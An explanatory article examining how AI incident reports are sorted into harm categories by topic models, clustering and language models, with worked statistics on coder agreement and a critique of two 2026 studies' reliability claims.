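# How reliable are machine-assisted taxonomies of AI harm?

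## How incident reports are turned into harm categories

An AI incident is a reported event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Examples include a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist, a caller using a cloned voice to persuade a mother that her daughter has been kidnapped, and police arresting the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not is called a hazard. Several organisations collect press reports of such events, and their collections now contain thousands of entries. To find patterns, researchers and public bodies sort the entries into a taxonomy, a set of named categories such as privacy, discrimination or fraud. Software does more and more of this sorting. The reliability of the result depends on whether repeating the work with another run of the software, another set of reports or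 other people would produce the same categories.

The reliability of harm categories matters because people count the incidents in each one and take the counts to lawmakers. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 professionals who work on AI risk. Campaigners said that evidence of rising harm would make their case far more persuasive to the few officials who can act on it. An adviser on EU policy said that a central record of how risks change would directly support updates to the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act.

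In January 2026, Booth reported in TIME that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination had fallen in 2025 (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). These trends came from a tool that sorts news reports with a language model, which Booth noted had not yet been fully validated. A fabricated election video could be classed as misinformation or as malicious use, depending on whether the coder goes by the falsehood or by the intent behind it. Part of the reported rise in malicious use and fall in misinformation may therefore depend on which rule coders follow.

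The breadth of the categories also affects the results. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They concluded that disclosure to investors leaves out most harm to the public, and that regulators should require more disclosure or hold companies to account in other ways. When they sorted incidents and disclosures into 24 risk types, half of the incidents had no matching disclosure before or after the event. The unmatched share was 42 percent with seven broader categories, and 26 percent when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. All three measures show a gap in disclosure, but the figure that a regulator would quote falls by almost half between the narrowest and the broadest.

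### The three main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. It grew out of work that its founder began in late 2018 (McGregor, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide which incident it belongs to. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the database in spring 2026. By mid-November, the newest incident on its front page was number 1828, which only roughly indicates the total.

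Independent researchers compile the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a review of reporting systems. Its curators choose entries by hand from public sources and take outside suggestions through a web form. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, drew 1,478 entries from the repository.

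The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. A media-tracking company, Event Registry, supplies clusters of news articles daily, and the OECD uses language models to decide which clusters describe an incident or a hazard (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). In early December 2026, AIM listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in total.

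These totals are not directly comparable because the collections define and count incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the AIID accepts near misses and that the AIAAIC definition includes an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", whereas the OECD separates incidents from hazards. The AIID also groups reports by incident, and in March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). AIM adds articles to an event for four days, so a later article on the same event is likely to create a second entry. After Allmendinger and colleagues removed hazards and merged duplicates across the three collections, 9,001 incidents remained, 6,129 of them from AIM. In the pooled collections, machine-filtered news therefore outnumbers hand-picked entries by about two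 to one.

Editors' choices about which incidents to look for also affect the counts. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incidents, which its editor, Atherton, sorted into ten thematic groups. The second largest, political influence operations, had 25 incidents, 14 of them about Kosovo. Atherton explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that reports about Kosovo's election had prompted a deliberate search of earlier local press coverage, and warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often a harm occurs.

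### Deriving categories and assigning incidents

Classification can mean deriving categories or assigning incidents to them. A person or an algorithm derives categories by working through a corpus (the collection of texts) and producing a list of harms. Assigning incidents means deciding where each one belongs in an existing list. Atherton did both at once. In most published work, different people carry out the two steps, often years apart, and we can learn little about one step from evidence about the other.

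Researchers usually turn incident reports into harm categories in one of three ways. In the first, a topic model or clustering algorithm groups the reports by the words in them, with no categories given in advance, and people then read a sample of each group and name it. Researchers at Fordham University used this method on AI incidents. Because each group serves as a category, the software creates the categories and assigns reports to them in a single step, but the groups have no meaning as harms until a person names them.

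In the second route, experts write a codebook, the definitions and rules a coder uses to choose a category, and people apply it. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which records the technical causes of an incident. The experts derive the categories through their own thinking and meetings, so a second team can test only the written rules.

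The third route is to have a language model do either step. To derive categories, an analyst gives the model batches of reports, asks for a list of harms that covers each batch, then has it merge the lists. To assign incidents, the analyst prompts the model with the codebook and one incident at a time. So far the large public efforts mostly use models for assignment. The OECD uses a model to attach harm types such as "Reputational" or "Economic/Property" to each event in AIM. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses one to classify AIID reports under five existing taxonomies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers.

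The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues illustrates how many decisions coding rules have to cover. The coder, a language model, may use only the incident's file and must support every label with a passage copied word for word. A label is void if its passage cannot be found. Harms alleged in a lawsuit count, but feared harms do not. When an incident involves several harms and the codebook allows only one, the coder picks the one the file focuses on. Each rule changes the category of some incidents, and another team could justify choosing differently.

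The same study shows why the two steps need separate evidence. Its two coders, both language models, agreed closely on the risk type. But the 24 risk types themselves came ready-made from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue whose makers had condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Close agreement on where an incident goes within that list is no evidence that a second team, starting from the same 1,725 risks, would also have arrived at these 24. (The AIID's own page on taxonomies still gives the number as 23.)

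Language models add their own randomness when choosing each word, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Above zero, the same prompt can give different labels on different days. The analyst also chooses the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and, when the model derives categories, the order of the reports. Changing the model can also change what a count means. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a small trained classifier gave each AIM incident exactly one harm type until November 2024. Entries now often have two. Until the OECD finishes relabelling the older entries with the new method, a chart that spans November 2024 mixes two ways of counting.

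### How the algorithms form groups

A typical AIID entry from 2026 describes a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who reportedly lost $14,000 in a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. Before most algorithms can group this report with others, an analyst has to turn it into numbers. The simplest way is a bag of words, a table with a row for each report and a column for each word, where each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that report. The table doesn't record word order, so "the chatbot threatened the user" and "the user threatened the chatbot" become identical.

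The analyst first has to decide whether to treat each news article or each incident as a document. If each article is a document, a scandal that fifty newspapers covered weighs fifty times as much as one that a single paper covered. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* avoided this by keeping one article per entry. The analyst also has to choose stop words, the words to delete because they carry no topic. "The" and "of" are easy choices, but AIID titles are also full of "reportedly", "purportedly" and "allegedly", which reflect the editors' caution and not the harm. Names are harder, because keeping "Waymo" and "Kosovo" may produce one group for a company and another for a country instead of harm categories. Wesslen (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science*, reviews research on these "forking paths" and reports that the results of topic models are sensitive to such early decisions,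 for which no settled rules exist.

Many analysts also replace the raw counts with a weight called TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a report by the logarithm of (number of reports ÷ number of reports that contain the word). In a corpus of 1,000 reports, the count of a word that occurs in all of them is multiplied by log 1 = 0, so the word drops out. The count of a word that occurs in 50 is multiplied by log 20, which is about 3 using natural logarithms.

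**Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA)** is the standard topic model. It rests on an imaginary account of how the reports came about:

1. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A topic about voice fraud would give high probabilities to "voice", "call" and "money".
2. Each report has its own mix of topics, perhaps 70 percent fraud and 30 percent celebrities.
3. For each word in the report, chance first picks a topic from the mix and then a word from the topic.

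The algorithm works backwards from the words to the topics and mixes that would make them probable. No computer can check every possibility, because their number grows exponentially, so all practical versions approximate. A common one, Gibbs sampling, begins by giving every word in every report a random topic. It then goes through the words again and again, and for each one draws a new topic k with a probability proportional to

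(other words of this report now in k + α) × (other uses of this word now in k + β) ÷ (all other words now in k + Vβ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The first factor favours topics that are already common in the report, and the rest favours topics in which the word is already common. After enough rounds, words that tend to occur together end up in the same topic. The "scam" and "cryptocurrency" of the Guelph report would pull each other into one.

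LDA chooses its initial topics at random, and every later draw is also random. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines these choices, makes a run repeatable, but a different seed can produce different topics. The analyst sets the number of topics and two parameters, α and β. A high α lets each report mix many topics, and a high β spreads each topic over many words. Wesslen cites a finding that LDA performs poorly with fewer than about a thousand documents. With one document per incident, the AIID is only slightly above that threshold.

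**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** starts from the table of TF-IDF weights, here with words as rows and reports as columns. Call it A. The algorithm looks for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product comes as close to A as possible:

A ≈ W × H, with no negative entries

W has a column for each topic and shows how much each word belongs to it, and H shows how much of each topic is in each report. With 5,000 words, 1,400 reports and 10 topics, W and H use 64,000 numbers to approximate the seven million in A, which works well only if words whose frequencies rise and fall together share a column. Negative numbers are not allowed, which keeps the result readable because a report cannot contain a negative amount of a topic. The algorithm fills W and H with starting values and adjusts each in turn until the error stops shrinking. If the starting values are random, different seeds can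 produce different solutions. Some software computes the starting values from A instead, so the result no longer depends on a seed, but it still depends on the number of topics and how the words are treated.

Analysts often choose the number of topics by trying several and keeping the one with the best coherence, a score for how well the leading words of each topic fit together. *A Topic Modeling Comparison Between LDA, NMF, Top2Vec, and BERTopic* (2022) did this with 31,800 tweets about travel and Covid-19. Coherence was highest with 14 topics for LDA and 10 for NMF. Since both methods were applied to the same tweets, neither number can simply be the number of subjects that people were tweeting about. The choice also depends on the criterion used. In an experiment that Wesslen cites, the models that best predicted unseen text tended to have topics that people found harder to interpret.

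**K-means** is older and simpler, and it gives each report one group where LDA and NMF give it a mixture. Each report is a point in space, with its word weights as coordinates. The algorithm

1. places k centres, usually at random;
2. assigns every report to the nearest centre;
3. moves each centre to the average position of its reports;
4. repeats the second and third steps until no report changes group.

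Each round reduces the sum of squared distances between reports and their centres. The process stops when another round can't improve the arrangement, even though a better one may exist. The result therefore depends on the starting centres, and so on the random seed. Most software runs k-means several times and keeps the best result. The analyst chooses k, and k-means always produces k groups, even if the corpus has no natural groups. It also assigns every report to a group, so an incident unlike any other is put in the group with the nearest centre.

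**BERTopic**, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, applies several methods in sequence. First, a language model turns each report into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places it close to texts with similar meanings. The Guelph report would end up near one about a "fake celebrity investment video" even if the two had almost no words in common. This step works best on whole sentences, so analysts leave the stop words in.

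Distances are hard to work with in hundreds of dimensions, so the second step, UMAP, reduces the embeddings to a handful of dimensions. It links each report to its nearest neighbours, then searches for a low-dimensional layout that keeps linked reports close. This search uses random sampling, and it is mainly here that BERTopic's random seed affects the result. The analyst chooses how many neighbours to link, and a lower number emphasises small local groups over the broad shape of the corpus.

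The third step, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions in the new space. It gradually raises the required density, tracks how clusters split and shrink, and keeps those that last over a wide range of densities. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of topics, and that minimum determines how rare a harm can be and still have a category. BERTopic's usual setting is 10. Atherton sorted the 148 reports in the AIID's summer batch into ten groups, including one with five members for economic and employment harms and one with eight for public-sector power and civil rights. Neither could have formed its own cluster at that setting. HDBSCAN also marks reports in sparse regions as noise, so an analyst must decide whether to drop them or assign them to the nearest cluster.

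The last step finds words that describe each cluster. BERTopic joins all reports in a cluster into one long text and gives each word the weight

(count of the word in the cluster) × log(1 + average number of words per cluster ÷ count of the word in all clusters)

Suppose clusters average 10,000 words. "AI" occurs 1,000 times in one cluster and 20,000 times overall, so it scores 1,000 × log 1.5, or about 405. "Scam" occurs 400 times in the cluster and 500 times overall, so it scores 400 × log 21, or about 1,218. "Scam" therefore ranks above "AI", as it should. Removing stop words at this stage changes only the words that the person naming the cluster sees, not the clusters themselves.

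All four algorithms produce groups of reports with a list of leading words for each group, and a person must then name the groups. A group with the leading words "video", "fake", "account" and "woman" could be named "impersonation", "online fraud" or "sexual abuse with synthetic images", and each name would lead a regulator to a different law. Two analysts can therefore publish different taxonomies from identical output, and fixing the seed would not prevent this.

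### Reliability, validity and the measurement of agreement

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a procedure, with another run or another coder, gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a category captures what its name describes. A procedure can be reliable without being valid. For example, the OECD's classifier from before November 2024 was of a kind that, once trained, gives the same sentence the same label every time, so its reliability over repeated runs was perfect. Yet the OECD reports that it scored 57 out of 100 for harm type on its test examples, which for a task with one label per incident means that it picked the expected label in 57 percent of cases. Poor reliability, however, does limit validity. If two coders using the same codebook put the same incidents in different categories, at least one coder's categories do not capture what their names describe.

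For assignment, the obvious measure of reliability is the share of incidents on which two coders agree. The trouble is that coders who guess also agree now and then, and with a rare harm they agree most of the time, because both nearly always answer no. Hence the use of measures that subtract chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected by chance. E is the sum, over all categories, of the share of incidents the first coder puts in a category multiplied by the share the second coder puts there. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

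Suppose that two coders go through 100 incidents and mark whether each involves some rare harm:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 incidents, so A = 0.90. Each says yes to 10 percent and no to 90 percent, so E = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with disagreement:

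α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

(This α is unrelated to the one in LDA.) For plain categories, Dₒ is the observed share of label pairs that differ, here 0.10. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the coders' labels differ. The example has 20 yeses and 180 noes, so Dₑ = 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.181, and α = 0.45. This is close to kappa because chance is calculated in nearly the same way for both. Alpha is more practical because it works with any number of coders and can use every incident that has at least two labels, which suits projects where each volunteer codes only part of the corpus. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, for instance on a severity scale.

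The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a third measure, AC1, because kappa can come out low for coders who agree on almost everything. AC1 has the same form as kappa, and only E differs. With q categories, and with m as the average share of incidents that the two coders put in a category,

E = (sum of m × (1 − m) over all categories) ÷ (q − 1)

In the example, E = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Many studies still quote the verbal scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which rates agreement on the same hundred incidents as "moderate" at 0.44 and "almost perfect" at 0.88.

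Kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in how they treat guessing. Kappa assumes that each coder guesses at their usual rate, which here is nine noes to every yes. Two coders guessing at that rate would agree on 82 of 100 incidents by chance. The actual coders agreed on 90, which is 8 of the 18 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 0.44. AC1 assumes that coders guess only on the hard incidents. Gwet reasons that when nearly all answers fall in one category, most incidents were probably easy and little of the agreement is luck. The two measures give the same result when the harm appears in about half the incidents. With 45 joint yeses, 45 joint noes and the same 10 disagreements, both are 0.80. The same codebook can therefore have a kappa of 0.80 on one corpus and 0.44 on another even though its coders disagree equally often, so a low kappa for a rare harm may partly reflect the rarity.

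AC1 has a worse weakness for anyone who cares about the rare harm itself. If the two coders never agree on a single case of it, with 90 joint noes, 10 disagreements and no joint yes, kappa falls to −0.05 while AC1 rises slightly, to 0.89. A study that reports only AC1 for a rare category could hide a complete failure to recognise it, so the table of counts should accompany any coefficient.

Each coder in the table found the harm in 10 incidents, but only 5 of those incidents are the same. None of the three measures shows that a report based on either coder's work would give the same total. A category count can therefore look perfectly reproducible even when the coders disagree about half the incidents in it.

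All three measures also require both coders to use the same list of categories. They can test how consistently coders assign reports to those categories, but they cannot compare taxonomies from two runs of a topic model, because "topic 3" in one run need not match "topic 3" in the other. Researchers compare such taxonomies with measures like the adjusted Rand index, which ignores category names and checks whether pairs of reports grouped together in one run are also grouped together in the other.

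## The view that machine-found harm categories are robust

Researchers can defend machine-found harm categories by showing that different algorithms find the same ones. LDA, k-means and HDBSCAN group reports in quite different ways, so if all three find a group about self-driving cars in the same collection, that group probably reflects the reports rather than a quirk of one algorithm. A group that only one algorithm finds deserves less trust.

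On this view, software also has advantages over a committee of experts, because it reads every report and can find harms that nobody had thought to list. Such help is needed. Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT, told TIME that because the AI Incident Database lacks a comprehensive structure, it is "very, very difficult to see patterns" across the whole database.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from two works of 2026, one on news reports and the other on Reddit posts.

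### Four algorithms on the same news reports

In *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni of Fordham University's business school applied four algorithms to 3,494 records from the OECD's monitor, AIM. The records run from January 2014 to October 2024. They combined each record's title, summary and subject tags (a field called "concepts") into a text of about 150 words. They then removed stop words, reduced the other words to their dictionary forms, and dropped any word that occurred in fewer than ten records, which left about 3,000 distinct words.

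For LDA they tried 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 topics. Coherence came out at 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.39, so they chose 15, although coherence is a poor guide to the right number. They then gave NMF 15 topics as well, to make the two comparable. For k-means they tried every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and settled on 3, using the silhouette score. This compares a record's average distance to the other members of its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster (b):

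s = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, while a score near 0 means records lie about as close to the next cluster as to their own. The three k-means clusters in this corpus scored 0.078, so there is very little separation between them.

The fourth method was a variant of BERTopic that started from TF-IDF weights instead of the usual language-model embeddings and required at least 15 records per cluster. It found 25 topics and left 377 records (10.8 percent) as outliers.

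The authors report that six themes "emerged consistently across methods". The number of records in each theme varies by method:

| Theme | K-means | BERTopic variant | LDA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 205 | 198 | 201 | 193 |
| Facial recognition | 481 | 362 | 363 | 353 |
| Deepfakes | none | 185 (pornography only) | 502 | 417 |
| ChatGPT and generative AI | none | 200 | 375 | 237 |
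| Social media platforms | none | 324 | 425 | 263 |
| Algorithmic bias | none | 255 | 1,035 | 352 |

The agreement in the top row is impressive, since four procedures each found about 200 records on self-driving cars, even though one made 3 groups and another made 25. The agreement is weaker further down the table. K-means made only three clusters, one of them a catch-all, so it could show at most two of the six themes, and the other four have support from at most three methods. LDA's group for algorithmic bias is four times the size of BERTopic's, and Raghupathi and colleagues call LDA's group a catch-all for general talk about AI.

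They also computed an "alignment" percentage for each pair of methods:

| Pair | Alignment |
|---|---|
| BERTopic variant and NMF | 96.4% |
| K-means and BERTopic variant | 91.0% |
| BERTopic variant and LDA | 86.5% |
| K-means and LDA | 84.9% |
| K-means and NMF | 84.4% |
| LDA and NMF | 81.6% |

They use such figures to derive a rule for regulators. A category with alignment above 80 percent is ready for standardised regulatory classification, and one between 66 and 80 percent may need context-dependent subcategories. Self-driving cars meet the higher threshold, at 84 to 89 percent, but facial recognition does not, at 66 to 68 percent. They also treat deepfakes as ready, although the only overlap they report for that theme, between NMF and LDA, is 71.9 percent.

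The OECD has since sorted AIM's contents by theme itself. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) groups media reports into 14 clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks how each cluster's share of coverage changes. Synthetic media and child safety both have counterparts among the Fordham topics. How strongly this overlap supports robustness depends on how the OECD formed the clusters, which neither its summary of the paper nor the monitor's methodology page explains. The overlap would be much stronger evidence if the clusters came from a second clustering run. If staff chose them by hand, it would show only that people and algorithms can both identify deepfakes as a category.

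### A taxonomy from Reddit posts

Clustering produces lists of words without definitions. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model instead. They worked with posts on Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 active forums, called subreddits.

To find posts about AI harm, they first wrote a prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, and tuned it on 124 posts they had labelled by hand. They then ran the prompt on a sample from all active subreddits, kept the 1,000 subreddits with the largest share of harm posts, and tuned the prompt again on 310 more posts. From those subreddits they collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, and the model flagged about 575,000 of them. For each flagged post, the model recorded six features, such as who suffered the harm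 and how severe the poster seemed to think it was, and wrote a summary of two or three sentences.

The model then derived the categories in three steps.

1. It extracted short concepts from each summary, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". There were 4.89 per post on average and 1.6 million in all. (Since 4.89 × 575,000 is 2.8 million, the total presumably counts repeated concepts once.)
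2. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, removing duplicates and differences of wording, until 43,000 were left.
3. It received the 20,000 most common of these in a single prompt and arranged them in two levels. The prompt asked for two to eight subcategories per category, each with a definition covering causes, effects and boundaries.

The resulting taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Finally, the model reread the full posts and labeled each with every category that fit, if it rated its own certainty at 70 percent or more.

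The definitions are clearly better than word lists because another coder can apply them. A false statement belongs under "Factual Hallucinations and Confabulations" if the model produced it by mistake, and elsewhere if a person set out to deceive. A coder classifying the fabricated election video from TIME's trend figures would at least know to ask whether someone meant to deceive.

Some of the counts also follow events outside the data. The model put 8,477 posts under grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. This timing supports the category's validity, because a group of unrelated complaints would be unlikely to peak at those moments. An expert list drawn from academic literature could easily have missed this category.

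Rowe and colleagues then compared their taxonomy with the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Two researchers judged separately whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each type and settled their differences by discussion. They found 13 types covered, 8 partly covered and 3 missing. The missing types were the centralisation of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. One partly covered type was cyberattacks and weapons, of which the Reddit list includes only cyberattacks. The Reddit list also has several harms that the MIT list lacks, including algorithms that set gig workers' pay and the burden on staff whose managers adopt AI too early.

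The comparison supports the view, since a model working from forum posts recovered at least part of 21 of the 24 types that experts had taken from the literature. But the standard for a match was loose. One MIT type could match several Reddit subcategories, and the researchers counted "Misleading AI Capabilities and Vendor Hype" as partial coverage of competitive dynamics, which is about developers racing each other. The two lists also may not be independent. The prompts contained no existing taxonomy, but the model's training data may well have included several.

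#### What people checked

Two researchers also examined samples from most stages of the work. The table shows their agreement before discussion, and its last column shows the share of the model's answers they accepted afterwards.

| What the researchers judged | Sample | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the post is about AI harm | 100 | 90.0% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 84.0% |
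| Who was affected | 14 | 85.7% | 0.00 | 0.84 | 92.9% |
| Who used the AI | 12 | 75.0% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 66.7% |
| The author's aim | 12 | 75.0% | 0.00 | 0.68 | 91.7% |
| Perceived severity | 8 | 87.5% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 100.0% |
| AI capability involved | 22 | 81.8% | 0.40 | 0.74 | 86.4% |
| Type of data involved | 26 | 84.6% | 0.51 | 0.78 | 80.8% |
| Whether the summary is factual | 100 | 92.0% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 93.0% |
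| Whether the summary is complete | 100 | 93.0% | 0.19 | 0.92 | 96.0% |
| Coverage of the MIT types | 24 | 87.5% | 0.79 | 0.82 | – |
| Categories assigned to a post | 60 | 71.7% | 0.31 | 0.65 | 89.2% |

This is far more checking than the Fordham paper reports, and most of the scores in the last column are good. In nearly every row, though, the researchers saw the model's answer and marked it right or wrong. Two people who both accept a plausible label count as agreeing, even if they would have chosen different labels on their own.

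The three kappas of zero come from very small samples in which, as Rowe and colleagues explain, one researcher gave the same verdict throughout. They prefer AC1 for that reason, and kappa is misleadingly low here. But AC1 can't show that a researcher would have noticed wrong labels when the samples contained hardly any. The eight posts on severity are very weak evidence under either measure.

The first row needs a closer look because everything else depends on it. The sample contained 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had rejected. The researchers accepted 35 of the flagged posts, a precision of 0.70. They reported a recall (the share of true harm posts that the model caught) of 0.97, which implies that they found one harm post among the 50 rejected. But in the full collection, rejected posts outnumber flagged ones nine to one. If one in 50 of those rejected posts is about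 AI harm, the model missed about 104,000 harm posts and correctly flagged about 402,000, so its recall was about 0.80. One missed post is too few for a reliable estimate, but the sample does not support a recall of 0.97 for the full collection.

A precision of 0.70 also means that some 172,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts are not about AI harm as the researchers defined it. They relied on the later assignment step to filter these out, but the published counts include only 21,629 posts under "Other". Many of the rest may have ended up in "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", by far the largest category, with 45 percent of all posts. The researchers concede that much of this category is routine complaints about usability.

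The bigger gap is in the second and third steps, where the model merged 1.6 million concepts and built the hierarchy. Nobody checked either step, though together they produced the taxonomy. The subcategory counts are a small sign that the model's tendencies shaped the outcome. The prompt allowed two to eight subcategories per category, yet eleven of the twelve categories have exactly four, and the twelfth has three. Harms discussed on Reddit are unlikely to divide so evenly. The cut from 43,000 concepts to 20,000 also removed the rarest ones before the model processed the concepts together, and rare concepts matter most in a taxonomy meant to catch emerging harms.

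Rowe and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a run repeatable, much as a fixed seed does. This doesn't show whether the result would change if the concepts arrived in different batches of 200 or if another model did the merging. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the comparison of models, prompts and settings to future work, which they expect to clarify how much of their result is "robust signal versus model artefact".

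Testing whether the categories were stable would have been inexpensive. Deriving and assigning them for all 18 months cost $127 of the project's $3,515 in model fees. The paper also lists a separate $68 run on 12 months of posts. If that run produced its own taxonomy, comparing it with the 18-month version would have been a first test of stability, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

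### What the alignment percentages measure

The Fordham study does compare methods, so the case for robustness depends heavily on its alignment figures. Raghupathi and colleagues define alignment as the percentage of documents "assigned to corresponding thematic categories across methods". They don't explain how they decided which categories correspond, which matters when one method has 3 categories and another has 25.

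A common solution is to match each topic to the cluster that contains most of its records, and then count the records that fall in the matched cluster. With these data, the resulting alignment cannot fall below 80.4 percent, because one of the three k-means clusters, "General AI & Platform Risks", holds 2,808 of the 3,494 records. Matching every topic to that cluster already yields 80.4 percent, and a better match for any topic can only raise the score. Even a topic model that assigned the records to 25 topics at random would score about 80.4 percent, since about 80 percent of each topic's records would come from the largest cluster and every topic would match it.

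If alignment has this meaning, the useful range is from 80.4 to 100. Rescaling works as it does for kappa:

(alignment − 80.4) ÷ (100 − 80.4)

On this scale, the 84.9 percent agreement between k-means and LDA becomes 0.23, the 84.4 percent between k-means and NMF becomes 0.20, and the 91.0 percent between k-means and BERTopic becomes 0.54. The paper labels the first two "good" and the third "strong", but the first two are close to what random groupings would produce.

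The 377 outliers complicate the third figure because the paper's definition allows any of the following floors. If the authors treated the outliers as one more group, the floor stays at 80.4 percent. If they left them out, 3,117 records remain, and the floor depends on where the outliers came from. If all 377 came from the giant cluster, the floor would be 78.0 percent, and 91.0 percent would rescale to 0.59. If none did, the floor would be 90.1 percent and the rescaled figure 0.09.

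Another reading fits the published numbers better. The table of percentages is titled "Cross-Method Maximum Alignment", so each figure may describe only the theme on which two methods agree best. NMF's self-driving topic has 193 records, of which 164 (85.0 percent) are also in LDA's self-driving topic. Those 164 are 81.6 percent of the 201 records in LDA's topic, which is exactly the alignment the table gives for LDA and NMF. The k-means figures also fit. The k-means self-driving cluster has 205 records, of which 174 would be 84.9 percent and 173 would be 84.4 percent. This match is weaker evidence, because with 205 records, about one in five percentages given to one decimal place will correspond to a whole number of records.

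The overlaps reported for single themes also count against the floor reading. They are at least 84 percent for self-driving cars and at least 66 percent for facial recognition. If LDA and NMF each have two topics that match the smaller k-means clusters that well, their alignment with k-means across the whole corpus should be at least 87 percent, but the table gives 84.9 and 84.4 percent.

So the low rescaled values are probably the wrong way to judge the study, but the better reading doesn't support the general claim either. On that reading, at least three of the six percentages are only about self-driving cars, so they don't show whether the methods agree on bias or social media. The study doesn't report the adjusted Rand index for each pair of complete groupings, although it had all the data needed to compute it.

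The four methods are also less independent than the argument from agreement requires. K-means, NMF and the BERTopic variant all started from the same table of TF-IDF weights. If the choice of stop words or the ten-record minimum distorted that table, the distortion affected all three. True BERTopic, which uses embeddings, would have been a more independent check. Every run used the same random seed, 42, so the results don't show what would have happened with another seed. The paper reports no check in which people coded the records themselves.

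Some of the study's arithmetic is also wrong. Raghupathi and colleagues count 1,288 incidents before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 2,206 after it. But their table of incidents by year has only 1,090 after 2022, with 892 in 2023 and 198 in the first ten months of 2024. The remaining 1,116 would have to come from December 2022, and the table has only 634 for all of 2022. The yearly counts add up to the full 3,494, so the split at ChatGPT's release is more likely to be the mistake, though both could be wrong. Raghupathi and colleagues also describe the rise from 12.0 to 95.9 incidents a month as 4.6-fold, when it is eightfold. Based on the yearly counts, the rate after 2022 is about 50 a month, a little more than double the earlier rate of 22.

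These errors don't affect the topics, because the algorithms never used the dates. But they make it harder to trust the alignment figures when the method behind them is unclear.

### The case for the compact themes

A defender of the robust view can accept all of this and still point to the self-driving cars. The paper gives enough detail to test the point without the alignment percentages. For four themes, Raghupathi and colleagues report both the size of the topic in NMF and LDA and the share of NMF's records that LDA put in the matching topic. From these one can work out how many records the topics have in common, and then compute kappa as if the two algorithms were coders answering yes or no to each theme:

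| Theme | NMF | LDA | In both | Share of NMF's records | Share of LDA's records | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 193 | 201 | 164 | 85% | 82% | 0.82 |
| Facial recognition | 353 | 363 | 258 | 73% | 71% | 0.69 |
| Deepfakes | 417 | 502 | 300 | 72% | 60% | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT and generative AI | 237 | 375 | 159 | 67% | 42% | 0.48 |

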